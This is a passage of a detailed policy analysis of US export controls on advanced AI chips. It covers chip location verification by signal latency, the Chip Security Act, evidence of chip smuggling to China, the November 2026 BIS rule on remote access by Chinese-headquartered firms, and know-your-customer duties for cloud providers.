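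The traditional way to check chips already in place is to send an inspector, who can compare the serial numbers in the racks with the shipping records. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that traces illicit networks through public records, says any serious effort to close the gaps should include "meaningful post-sale end-user verification". Ansari suggests borrowing a standard from nuclear inspection, that equipment should show signs of tampering, because nobody can make tampering impossible.

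The value of an inspection depends a good deal on surprise. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects to the bill's reference to "periodic" audits, which would let an operator hide problems before the inspectors came. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise, but the point is hard to dispute. Even a surprise inspection of Indosat's site, however, would have found nothing wrong, because all 32 racks were where the paperwork said they should be.

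### Measuring where a chip is

Inspectors cannot be everywhere, so several proposals would have each chip report its own position. The method uses the fact that no signal travels faster than light.

1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and the time that has passed.

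The time sets an upper limit on the distance:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. Suppose a server in Singapore sends a request to a chip and gets a valid reply 6 milliseconds later. The chip is then at most 200 × 6 ÷ 2 = 600 kilometers away. It could be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometers away, but not in Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometers away. A reply from Hong Kong through fiber would take at least 26 milliseconds. A cautious regulator would assume the speed of light in a vacuum, since radio links are faster than fiber. This raises the limit to 900 kilometers, which still excludes Hong Kong.

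Only a quick reply helps narrow down a chip's location. Indirect cables and busy equipment add delay that nothing can remove, so a chip may seem farther away than it is but never closer. If the same chip in Kuala Lumpur took 30 milliseconds to reply, the fiber limit would be 3,000 kilometers, and Hong Kong would be within range again even though the chip had not moved. The method therefore needs trusted servers fairly close to the data centers. It also needs a key that nobody can extract from the chip, because otherwise the test would locate only the key.

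The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A signal in fiber travels that distance and back in about a third of a millisecond. This accuracy is more than enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not enough to tell Singapore from the Malaysian data centers just across the strait, or one company's building from the next.

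Nvidia already has software of this kind in use. Its Fleet Intelligence tool covers more than 100,000 chips and uses operating data and communication delays to assess whether they are at authorized sites, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia announced the tool in December 2025 as a way for customers to monitor their own equipment. In November 2026, the company reportedly made monitoring a condition of official partner status in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

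On November 30 Nvidia went further and said it would require all "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, quotes the company's aim of fighting "possible smuggling and diversion". Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gave no start date.

Unlike most of the mechanisms in Ansari's review, this software is already in use, but its deployment doesn't test how well it catches smugglers. It covers 100,000 chips, a figure that doesn't measure how often it would detect that one had moved. The chips that matter most may also be the ones that stop reporting. Someone would then have to find out whether a silent chip is broken, switched off or in another country, which would probably still require sending an inspector.

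### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some form of verification. Members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. That version, which Rehman quotes, gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that go abroad. The mechanism must allow reliable checks on whether a chip has gone to a prohibited destination.

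The bill would allow on-site audits or company attestations as well as signals from the chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Commerce Department would choose among them, so it could require chips to report when they come online or accept only paperwork.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this." Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm the account, which Newsroom America summarizes. Nvidia later decided to require Fleet Intelligence, which makes Foster's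 version easier to believe, at least for software that identifies the country a chip is in. The committee text also requires only techniques that are feasible on the day the law takes effect, which answers part of the association's complaint.

In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add the Chip Security Act and two other chip measures to the annual defense bill, and Beijing denounced this as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures on December 3 (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). He was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The act had not become law as of December 4, but its chances look good because Congress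 has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the three measures, wants every exported chip tagged "so we can tell what country it goes to," which is about what location verification can show. Foster plans a more ambitious bill for 2027, which would require an advanced chip to have a license to operate and prevent it from connecting until someone had verified it. Such a license could in principle lapse if the owner served the wrong customer, which would extend hardware control to how chips are used. Whoever issued the licenses could also shut down data centers all over the world, a power that host countries are unlikely to welcome.

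### What is known about diversion

All of these instruments correctly assume that chips are leaking. According to Faisal, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on December 3 that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. The number of chips smuggled is much less certain.

C4ADS searched Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate data for restricted Nvidia chips. In the trade data it identified 50 shipments, together worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The average shipment was worth $268,000, less than the roughly $435,000 Datasection paid for each of its eight-chip servers in Osaka. Shipments that small are easy to miss at a border. India, one of the transit countries, is not among the five that the November 2026 rule singled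 out.

The Chinese records show that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026 for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. Companies without the usual credentials supplied the chips, bundled into contracts worth millions of dollars. Most of the buyers have ties to the Chinese government and the defense industry, according to C4ADS. Fifty-six chips are too few to train a leading model, but a laboratory with military work may care more about having its own machines than about how many it has.

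C4ADS says its figures "almost certainly understate" the true volume. The government records cover only about six months, and the count includes only chips that a document names explicitly. A smuggler who writes "computer parts" on the form is not in the data. The findings are best read as a minimum, and they offer no basis for estimating the total. (C4ADS also studied the ownership of Megaspeed, a separate matter from the shipments it traced.)

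The criminal cases point to larger quantities. Singapore has charged an executive, a Chinese national, over purchases of 917 servers that may contain Nvidia chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. If each server held eight, that would be more than 7,300 chips, over a hundred times the number C4ADS found at Chinese universities. The executive has not been convicted. As of November 2026, Malaysia was investigating whether hardware imported by a Megaspeed subsidiary had since left the country, but had not found that any of it went to China.

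C4ADS could document about $15 million in diversion. Indosat's racks alone cost about $100 million, and lawyers say INF Tech used them without anyone breaking the law. Because smuggling is secret, its true scale could be many times greater, so the comparison doesn't prove that rental is the bigger channel. But it suggests that stopping every smuggled server would still leave a great deal of Chinese computing untouched.

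### The right place and the wrong user

Critics of hardware control object that a chip can pass every location check while being used by a company that could never have bought it. INF Tech's chips in Jakarta would have passed, as would the 5,000 in Osaka that reportedly serve Tencent. Better tracking does not help, because the chips are where they should be. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has in effect accepted this objection. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the new rule as a way to stop the use of remote computing in third countries to get around the existing restrictions.

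Defenders of hardware control can reply that no rule about use would work without it. If Chinese companies could freely import the chips, they would not need Indosat or Datasection, and requiring foreign providers to turn them away would achieve nothing. The penalties also depend on controlling hardware. Even the remote-use part of the November 2026 rule requires licenses for chips rather than logins, and data centers that ignore it risk restrictions on future deliveries.

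The threat of cutting off a provider's supply of new chips is serious as long as Nvidia keeps improving its products, because a provider with only older chips would soon struggle to compete on price. The threat is weaker against an operator content with the machines it already has, and it will weaken overall if Chinese chips become a good substitute.

The reply is right about enforcement, which is a good reason to keep the hardware controls, but a rule about users is still needed. Officials can threaten to withhold Indosat's next delivery only if they know whom it serves, and they can't learn that from a serial number or a signal delay.

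## The view that control should follow the customer's headquarters

A rental contract at least names a customer, which a serial number cannot do. Many US lawmakers, and BIS since November 2026, would therefore base the rules on which company gets the computing and which country that company answers to. INF Tech would then face a restriction in Jakarta as well as in Shanghai.

The best reason for basing control on the customer's headquarters is that the customer keeps the model. Once the customer has taken it home, as the four engineers did from Malaysia, the host country's power to switch off the chips matters much less. China can make demands of INF Tech wherever the company rents chips. If the concern is what Beijing might do with a powerful model, the home country of the company that trained it is a better guide to the risk than the location of the data center.

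The older rules also left a gap. A Chinese company needed a US license to buy an H100 for its subsidiary in Malaysia, but not to rent one from a nearby data center. The Bureau of Industry and Security calls its new control "a logical extension of existing controls", which seems right on this point.

The gap may be large. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, cites reports that China could be renting the equivalent of 670,000 H100s. If so, rental would raise China's total access to advanced AI compute by about 60% in 2026. That estimate is based on other people's estimates, but even a tenth as much rented compute would far exceed the smuggling that C4ADS could document.

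### Subsidiaries and affiliates

BIS has applied a headquarters test to chip sales since October 2023, so a company based in China needs a license for advanced chips even if it wants them delivered to a subsidiary in a friendlier country. The rules became less clear after BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, in January 2025 and declined to enforce it four months later. Morrison Foerster describes uncertainty about whether the parts of that scheme that repeated older guidance still apply.

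BIS addressed the subject again on May 31, 2026, in guidance on the overseas subsidiaries of firms headquartered in China. According to the November 2026 rule, existing law requires a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips for a company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in a country of concern. These countries are Macau and the members of Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed states, which includes China. Alibaba's Singapore unit, Apex, would have needed a license to buy such chips, even when an ordinary Singaporean company would not, but it could still rent them.

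A separate rule, the "affiliates rule," was based on ownership. The Entity List names particular organizations, and a listed company could often avoid its effects by buying through a subsidiary with a different name. On September 29, 2025, BIS extended the list's restrictions to foreign companies in which listed organizations hold at least 50%, directly or indirectly. The rule added stakes together, so it covered a company owned 30% by one listed firm and 25% by another. It also covered companies owned by organizations on the US list of military end users and by certain parties under US sanctions.

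The affiliates rule would not have stopped the rentals in Jakarta and Osaka. INF Tech was not on the Entity List, so the rule would not have covered companies it owned. Inspur was on the list, but the one-third stake that PC Gamer reported in Aivres's parent is less than the half that the rule requires. An ownership rule based on a list works only if officials have already listed the right company, whereas a headquarters rule covers every company from the country, including ones officials have never heard of.

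China responded within ten days, on October 9, 2025, when its commerce ministry announced that some goods made abroad would need a Chinese export license if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. Rare earths are metals used in magnets, motors and chipmaking equipment, and China refines most of the world's supply. The ministry also adopted a 50% ownership test for subsidiaries of foreign companies on its own control lists. Chinese officials cited the affiliates rule among their grievances.

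Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea on October 30, and both governments then suspended their measures for a year. The US suspension ran from November 10, 2025 to November 9, 2026, and the affiliates rule would return the next day unless BIS acted again. If the rule did return, the listing of Apex on November 23 also covers any foreign company that Apex owns at least half of.

The exchange is a reason for caution about nationality rules in general. A control on shipments to Malaysia mostly concerns Malaysia and the seller, but a control on every Chinese company's subsidiaries openly targets China, which has materials that American manufacturers cannot easily replace.

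### What the November 2026 rule asks of a seller

The remote-use part of the rule is a new section of the export regulations, § 744.24. It requires a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips, and the computers and related software that go with them, to certain data centers. The requirement applies when the seller has "knowledge" that the data center will provide direct or indirect access to more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power, to or for a company that is headquartered in a country of concern or has its ultimate parent there. BIS will judge applications case by case, which gives a seller a better chance of approval than if the customer were a listed company such as Apex.

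BIS can infer knowledge when a seller deliberately avoids the facts. The INF Tech sale would have been an easy case, because Aivres had itself found INF Tech as the customer before Indosat bought the racks. The case of Datasection's supplier would have been less clear, because Datasection had described its client only as one of the largest cloud providers in the world. But few companies fit that description and several of them are Chinese, so a careful supplier would have asked which one it was.

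The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule requires sellers and data centers to conduct "robust due diligence" on their customers, including anyone in a country of concern who owns or controls the customer, even through other companies. This duty is wider than the license test. A company with its headquarters in Singapore and a wealthy owner in Shanghai may pass the test, but the supplier still has to look into the owner. Such ownership is harder to establish in practice.

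The words "direct or indirect" cover access through intermediaries. Tencent reportedly rented through NowNaw Japan, and the rule would count that as indirect access by Tencent. The "ultimate parent" test covers subsidiaries. The Chinese developer in the hard-drive case replaced its Singaporean subsidiary with a Malaysian entity that had local directors, but its ultimate parent presumably stayed the same.

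The test also leaves out some users in China. A German carmaker's research office in Shanghai has a German parent, so renting chips for it does not trigger this provision. The provision also does not cover an engineer in Beijing who works remotely for a Canadian start-up. But it does cover a Chinese company's laboratory in Paris, even if everyone who works there is French.

US export law usually exempts a foreign-made product if controlled American parts make up only a small share of its value. Morrison Foerster explains that this *de minimis* allowance does not apply here, so a foreign manufacturer cannot exempt an American chip from the rule by building it into its own expensive server.

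### How much computing is 12,000,000 TPP?

The number of chips needed to cross the threshold depends on the chip. As calculated from Nvidia's specifications, an H100 has a TPP of 15,832:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

757 H100s stay below the threshold, and 758 exceed it by only 656 TPP. For a server with eight of the newer B200 chips, Nvidia lists 72,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second with sparsity. That is 9,000 trillion per chip, or 4,500 trillion without sparsity, and multiplying by 8 bits gives a TPP of 36,000. Dividing the threshold by 36,000 gives 333.3, so the 334th B200 exceeds it.

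The known clusters are well above it.

| Cluster | Chips | TPP per chip | Total TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech, Jakarta | 2,304 Blackwells | 36,000 (assuming the B200's figure) | 83 million | 6.9 |
| Tencent, Osaka | 5,000 B200s | 36,000 | 180 million | 15 |
| Tencent, Sydney | 10,000 B300s | At least 36,000 | At least 360 million | At least 30 |
| ByteDance, Malaysia (planned) | About 36,000 Blackwells | 36,000 (assuming the B200's figure) | About 1.3 billion | About 108 |

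INF Tech could have stayed below the threshold with at most four of its 32 racks. Tencent could rent 41 of the 625 servers in Osaka, based on Datasection's eight chips per server. Those 41 servers would cost about $9 million a year to rent at the rate implied by the Osaka contract.

Nine million dollars still buys a useful amount of chip time. At 16 bits, hardware with a combined 12,000,000 TPP performs 750,000 trillion operations per second, whichever chips supply it. At that speed, a training run of 10²⁵ operations, the point at which the EU presumes systemic risk, takes about 154 days. Real runs are slower, and at 40% of the theoretical speed the same run would take nearly 13 months. By then, competitors with larger clusters would have moved on to newer models. The 12,000,000 TPP threshold seems low enough to keep Chinese companies from training leading models at a single site, and high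 enough not to affect most ordinary business customers.

TPP measures speed, so on its face the threshold doesn't account for how long chips are rented. A Chinese company that rents 1,000 H100s for one afternoon exceeds it, but one that rents 700 for a whole year does not, even though it gets more than six million chip-hours.

BIS has also not made clear whose computing counts toward the total. Its explanation of the rule refers to access for "an entity" in one place and "companies" in another. Suppose ten unrelated Chinese firms each rent 100 H100s at the same site. Together they use about 15.8 million TPP, which is over the threshold, but each firm uses only about 1.6 million. A data center would need to know which reading applies before signing the eighth firm. Morrison Foerster says the threshold and the way computing is totaled are key issues for comments to BIS, which are due by January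 19, 2027.

The rule does prevent one simple way of dividing the work, because it counts "linked data centers" as one site. These are sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Three linked sites that each provide 300 H100s to Tencent would count as one site providing 900, or about 14.2 million TPP. Most large cloud providers run their sites roughly this way, so one Chinese account could use up the allowance for a whole region.

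If a data center serves Chinese companies above this threshold, the license requirement, read literally, also covers new chips for an American tenant in the same building. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider keeping the computing they provide to companies from countries of concern separate from the rest. Some operators may decide it is simpler to refuse those companies.

### Customers who arrive later

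The rule also covers changes of use after the sale, because a condition that applied only on the day of sale would be easy to avoid. Indosat, for example, could have bought the racks for Indonesian customers and signed INF Tech a month later. If a data center starts providing Chinese companies with more than the threshold after the chips have arrived, whoever makes the transfer needs a license, whether that is the owner, the operator or someone else. Morrison Foerster notes that this holds even for someone who had no part in the original sale. A Malaysian firm that buys used servers from another Malaysian firm may have to apply for a US license before it accepts a customer from Shenzhen.

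Data centers that already served Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days from November 19, 2026, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Applying by then may not be enough, so a provider that filed on time could still miss the deadline if BIS is slow. Those who continue without a license "face future export restrictions". Indosat would then have trouble buying the next generation of chips, but the 32 racks would keep running.

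BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", such as those online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each customer. The agency says these do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption matters a great deal to ByteDance and Alibaba, which need large numbers of chips to rank videos and products. It also reduces the main weakness of a nationality test, which is that it treats a Chinese shopping site the same as a Chinese weapons laboratory.

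But the exemption depends on what the chips are used for, so a provider that wants to rely on it must know more than its customer's nationality. The same servers can rank videos during the day and train a language model at night, and a provider that does not monitor its customers' work must trust ByteDance's account of how it uses them. Recommender systems have also been adopting methods from language models, which makes the two uses harder to distinguish even when the customer is honest. BIS chose to consider use as well as headquarters, which is fairer than a test based on headquarters alone but will be harder to enforce.

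### A condition on the chip or a license for the login

The November 2026 rule attaches a condition to the export of the chip and does not treat logging in as an export. Wiley Rein (2026), in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, reads it as narrowing the agency's 2009 position on cloud computing without entirely overturning it. BIS may license the export of a chip to Jakarta, and the license can depend on what will happen to the chip there. Export controls have long worked this way. A pump may need an export license because the buyer will use it in a chemical weapons plant, even though using a pump has never required a US license.

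The technique fits changes of use less well, because the chip stays where it is. In these cases BIS relies on the concept of an in-country transfer. On this view, a Malaysian data center transfers its chips when it takes on Tencent as a large customer.

The Remote Access Security Act would control access directly. The text of U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* that the House passed adds "remote access" to the acts that the president may control, alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. It defines remote access by several conditions:

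- A foreign person uses an item under US jurisdiction through a network connection.
- The person does so from somewhere other than the place where the item is.
- The access is purposeful, knowing, reckless or negligent.
- The Secretary of Commerce has determined that the use could pose a serious risk to US national security or foreign policy.

Because negligence is a lower standard than knowledge, a provider that should have realized who its customer was could be liable even if it suspected nothing, although the bill leaves the standard for criminal guilt unchanged. The bill would also let BIS ban offenders from remotely accessing controlled items or providing such access. The usual ban now covers shipments, so it has little effect on a company that only rents access.

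The House text does not mention China, headquarters or AI chips. BIS would have to decide by regulation which customers and items need a license. Commerce would have to keep two congressional committees informed about the risk, the method and the likely effect on the US economy, but it would not need their approval.

The Senate version is closer to a headquarters rule. According to IAPS, it covers foreign persons "of concern", which include any entity located or headquartered in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The word "located" would cover the German carmaker's Shanghai office, which the November rule leaves out. The Senate version is also narrower than the House's because it applies only to items on the Commerce Control List and only to rented infrastructure, where the customer gets more or less bare machines. A Chinese developer could still train the same model through a managed service,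 in which the provider runs the machines and the developer supplies the data and settings. IAPS recommends covering these services too. It thinks the House text is broad enough to cover finished software, which could give BIS power over foreigners' use of American AI models.

### Data centers inside the United States

The two legal devices differ most for data centers in the United States. The November 2026 rule applies when someone exports or reexports chips, or transfers them within a foreign country. BIS refers to data centers "wherever located", but its summary of the rule describes overseas ones, and Nvidia's sale of a chip to a data center in Virginia involves no export, reexport or foreign transfer that would require a license. Tencent could therefore leave Osaka and rent 5,000 B200s in Virginia without a license under this rule.

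This is a strange result for a policy based on nationality. There is reason to worry less about Virginia, because US courts can order an American provider to hand over its records or close an account, but Tencent would get the same model from either place.

The Remote Access Security Act would remove the difference. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains that items subject to the export regulations include everything in the United States, so BIS could require a license for remote use of American data centers. The definition also covers foreign persons who are inside the country. A Chinese citizen on a work visa in San Francisco who logs in to chips in Oregon is a foreign person using an item from another location. The bill would allow BIS to write a rule that broad, though BIS may never do so.

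Another, milder bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let American providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). The two House members who introduced it in June 2026 worry specifically about adversaries who rent computing power from US-based companies.

### Where the bill stands

The House passed an earlier version of the Remote Access Security Act in September 2024, but the Senate did not. Representative Mike Lawler reintroduced the bill in April 2025, and the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 51–0. The Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) shows that on January 12, 2026, Lawler moved to suspend the rules, a shortcut that requires a two-thirds majority. The House passed the bill 369–22. Two Republican and two Democratic senators back the Senate version, which went to the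 Banking Committee. Freshfields reported in July that it was still waiting for a vote and might pass as part of the annual defense bill.

On December 8, 2026, a senior House Republican released the text of that defense bill, which runs to more than 4,000 pages. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the bill would tighten China's access to AI chips and that three chip-related measures had gained momentum. The House could vote within days. The Remote Access Security Act may soon become law if it is one of the three. Otherwise, unless the Senate passes it separately, it will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors will have to introduce it a third time.

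### Did BIS have the authority?

Supporters of the Remote Access Security Act have given opponents of the November 2026 rule a useful argument. Senator Dave McCormick's office (2025), in *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, said the export control statute does not explicitly address remote access. In a statement quoted by Latham & Watkins, McCormick went further, saying BIS "has no authority to require a license" when bad actors train models on chips they reach remotely. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), an endorsement by an advocacy group, likewise presents the bill as extending the statute to remote access. If Congress has to change the law before BIS can control access, BIS may have gone too far by acting first.

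BIS can answer that it licenses chips and does not regulate remote access. That answer is convincing for a new shipment to Jakarta, since the statute plainly covers exports and BIS has long considered end use. It is less convincing when the chips are already installed and only the customer changes. A data center could argue that it remains the end user, that renting out computing power was its end use from the start, and that BIS said in 2009 that its rules did not cover such a service. A legal challenge would probably focus on this point.

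The same opinion matters for deals that companies made before the rule. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's current claim about the legal status of data centers that already served Chinese companies "contestable." Those providers can say that they relied on the agency's published reasoning. BIS could reply that the opinion covered the service and never excused an unlawful shipment, such as one of chips that a provider had really bought on a Chinese company's behalf. That reply might work against Megaspeed, if the records of Apex's deposits mean what they seem to mean, but it would not work against every provider with a Chinese customer.

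The rule's authorship is also unusual. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council, which advises the president, had written the rule and directed the work. Critics can ask why the agency that runs export controls did not draft its own rule. This seems a weaker ground for a challenge than the treatment of installed chips, because BIS did issue the rule, and a rule this important concerns more than one department.

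### Companies that move

A test based on headquarters also gives companies a reason to move their headquarters. Opening a subsidiary in Singapore does not help a Chinese developer pass the test while its ultimate parent is in China. But a founder who moves both the parent and the head office may pass with the same engineers and investors. The required ownership checks might alert a supplier to this, although Chinese ownership alone does not trigger the license requirement. BIS could still put the company on the Entity List, which applies regardless of where a company is headquartered, but officials would have to notice the company first.

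## The view that cloud providers and AI companies should check their customers

Some researchers and lawmakers would give cloud providers and AI companies the main duty to find out who their customers are and to stop serving those that should not have access, because these firms deal with the customers directly. Even a company that moves its headquarters from Shenzhen to Singapore has to open an account with one of them. That firm takes the order, sends the bills and can cut off the service, often before any official has heard of the customer.

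Governments already use private firms to check customers. Banks identify their customers and report suspicious payments, and airlines check passengers' identities and refuse to board some. Far fewer cloud providers than banks would need to take part, because few providers have enough chips to train a leading model.

### A bank's checks, applied to chips

A detailed early proposal came from Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They wanted the US government to require checks on customers whose total computing passed a threshold, set at first near the amount that developers had used to train models such as GPT-4. A provider can estimate the total from its own bills:

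total operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds of use

Suppose the threshold is 10²⁵ operations, the figure in the EU's AI Act. A customer running 5,000 H100s at full theoretical speed on 16-bit numbers would reach it in about 23 days. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold, which would come on about days 12 and 19. If the customer has not passed the checks by the time it reaches the threshold, the provider ends its access.

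A running total would also catch long rentals that stay below the speed limit in the November 2026 rule. In a year, 700 H100s could perform about 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations. But the total would include trial runs and all the customer's other computing. Egan and Heim estimate that a developer may use two to four times as much computing as the training run needs, so some customers would cross the threshold without doing any single training run that large.

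Above the threshold, the provider would collect proof of incorporation and the names of directors and board members. It would also collect the birth date, nationality, home address and identity number of every beneficial owner, meaning anyone who owns a quarter of the company or has substantial control over it. The provider would check the answers against government registries, ask in general terms what the computing was for, and look into anyone the customer sublet the machines to.

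The provider would have to report the customer to the government if it found certain warning signs. Egan and Heim's examples include an owner based in a country of concern, large flows of data to or from such a country, money of unclear origin, and a request for far more computing power than developers of leading models typically use.

Egan and Heim proposed requiring a license to serve organizations on the Entity List above the threshold, but they did not propose a ban on Chinese customers. Otherwise, they would have used the checks to learn who was using how much computing power. Under such a scheme, a company like INF Tech, which was not on the list, would have had to identify itself but could have kept renting.

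### Four roles for a provider

Five months later, Heim and a larger group proposed four roles for cloud providers in *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) and judged how well providers could perform each one.

- As a *securer*, the provider protects its customers' models and data from theft. Good locks, firewalls and access controls will stop most opportunists, but not hackers with a state behind them.
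- As a *record keeper*, it stores customer details and usage data that investigators can ask for later. Providers already do most of this for billing.
- As a *verifier*, it actively checks who the customer is and whether the customer has described its work truthfully. The paper rates identity checks as likely feasible for large customers, though a provider can see only part of what a customer runs.
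- As an *enforcer*, it restricts or closes the account. Providers do this routinely, but they cannot block one particular model without looking at the customer's code or data.

A provider can keep excellent records and still not know who its customer is. In the hard-drive case, the data center's files would have correctly listed a Malaysian company with three Malaysian directors. Heim and colleagues point out that customers can fake much of what they tell a provider about themselves, including names, payment details and the internet addresses they log in from. They can hardly fake the number of hours the provider bills them for. The provider therefore has much better information about how much computing was used than about who ordered it.

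The paper suggests borrowing "enhanced due diligence" from finance for customers with the money and motive to hide. A bank, for example, may commission an intelligence report on a company's real owners. Such checks are slow and expensive, but negotiating a contract for thousands of chips is also slow and expensive.

### The rule proposed in 2024

The United States came close to making customer checks a general duty. In January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* proposed that US cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer*, the proposal would also have required providers to make sure that foreign resellers ran their own identification programs, and to report certain transactions involving large AI models that could be used for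 malicious hacking.

Cloud companies objected to the proposed rule. The i2Coalition (2024), an industry group, said the rule had no coherent scope and did not explain what an adequate program would look like. The group also said the definition of a US provider "ignores market realities" about who has access to customer information. The last objection has some merit, because a company that rents machines to a reseller may never deal with the people who use them.

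The proposal rested on two executive orders. President Trump issued the first in January 2021 to deal with foreign hackers, and it was the basis for the identity checks. President Biden's AI order of October 2023 was the basis for the reports on large models, and Trump later revoked it. The identity checks could have survived the revocation, but AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, listed the rule as still not enacted in a summary based on a March 2025 copy. In June 2026 members of Congress were writing a bill about customer checks in the cloud, which suggests that BIS had not finalized the rule by then.

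Even if the rule had been in force, it would probably not have covered the rentals in Jakarta, Osaka and Malaysia. Indosat and Datasection are not US providers, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that a US provider ran the Malaysian data center or that any of the three was reselling an American company's service.

### Customer checks as a condition of buying chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has more influence over foreign data centers when they want to buy American chips. It used that influence in China with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since January 15, 2026. Until then, BIS presumed it would refuse licenses for advanced chips going to China. It now considers applications case by case for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.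 The H200 qualifies, but the B200, with a TPP of 36,000, does not.

The seller has to certify a good deal in return, including four points about remote use:

1. No organization on the Entity List, and no military or military-intelligence user, will get remote access to the chips.
2. The buyer has procedures for checking its customers, and the seller has sent BIS a description of them.
3. BIS has a list of the intended remote users who will rent the chips from China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of those places.
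4. If the buyer rents out the chips, neither it nor its customers will pass on model weights trained on them to users whom the license application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees. They will not give barred parties remote access to anything trained on the chips either.

The last condition indirectly controls model weights. BIS never enforced its general control on weights, but it can refuse to license a chip unless the buyer accepts limits on what happens to the resulting model. Read literally, the condition would prevent a Chinese developer that rents these chips from publishing its model weights, as several leading Chinese developers do.

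The third condition covers location as well as headquarters, so a German carmaker's research office in Shanghai would have to appear on the list. This is broader than the test BIS adopted ten months later in its November 2026 rule, which also introduced a due-diligence requirement for data centers abroad.

Customer checks are hard to rely on when the buyer in China does the checking. A Chinese cloud company has to keep out users connected with the Chinese military and describe its methods to an American exporter, who passes the description to the US government. BIS says it will routinely confirm the certifications by any methods it considers appropriate, but it cannot send inspectors into a Chinese data center without the Chinese government's consent. That government can also make demands of both the provider and the customer, so even a provider that knows exactly who its customers are may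 have strong reasons not to tell BIS.

The rule also kept BIS's presumption of refusal for exports to Chinese companies outside China. Oddly, ByteDance would therefore have a better chance of getting H200s for Beijing than for its own site in Malaysia, even though the Malaysian government could cut the power to that site.

### The Cloud Security Act

Neither of the 2026 rules requires a provider in Virginia to check a Chinese customer who rents chips already there. On June 26, 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act to deal with such customers. According to IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026), the sponsors say existing law prevents companies from disclosing customers' content or records to the government. A provider that suspects a customer of working for a foreign military therefore takes a legal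 risk if it reports its suspicion. The bill would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department.

Accounts of the bill differ on whether providers would also have to check their customers. Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026) cites the bill's text as requiring customer checks to determine whether certain foreign entities are training AI models in American data centers. Moolenaar likewise said the bill would require companies to verify their users' identities, but Gottheimer spoke of giving companies the legal clarity to report.

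Both descriptions could be right if providers had to check their customers but did not have to report what they found. A provider would then have to find out that a Chinese military laboratory was training a model on its machines, but could keep the discovery to itself. Voluntary reporting without compulsory checks would still help a provider that already wanted to cooperate, but would not affect one that preferred not to know what its customers were doing.

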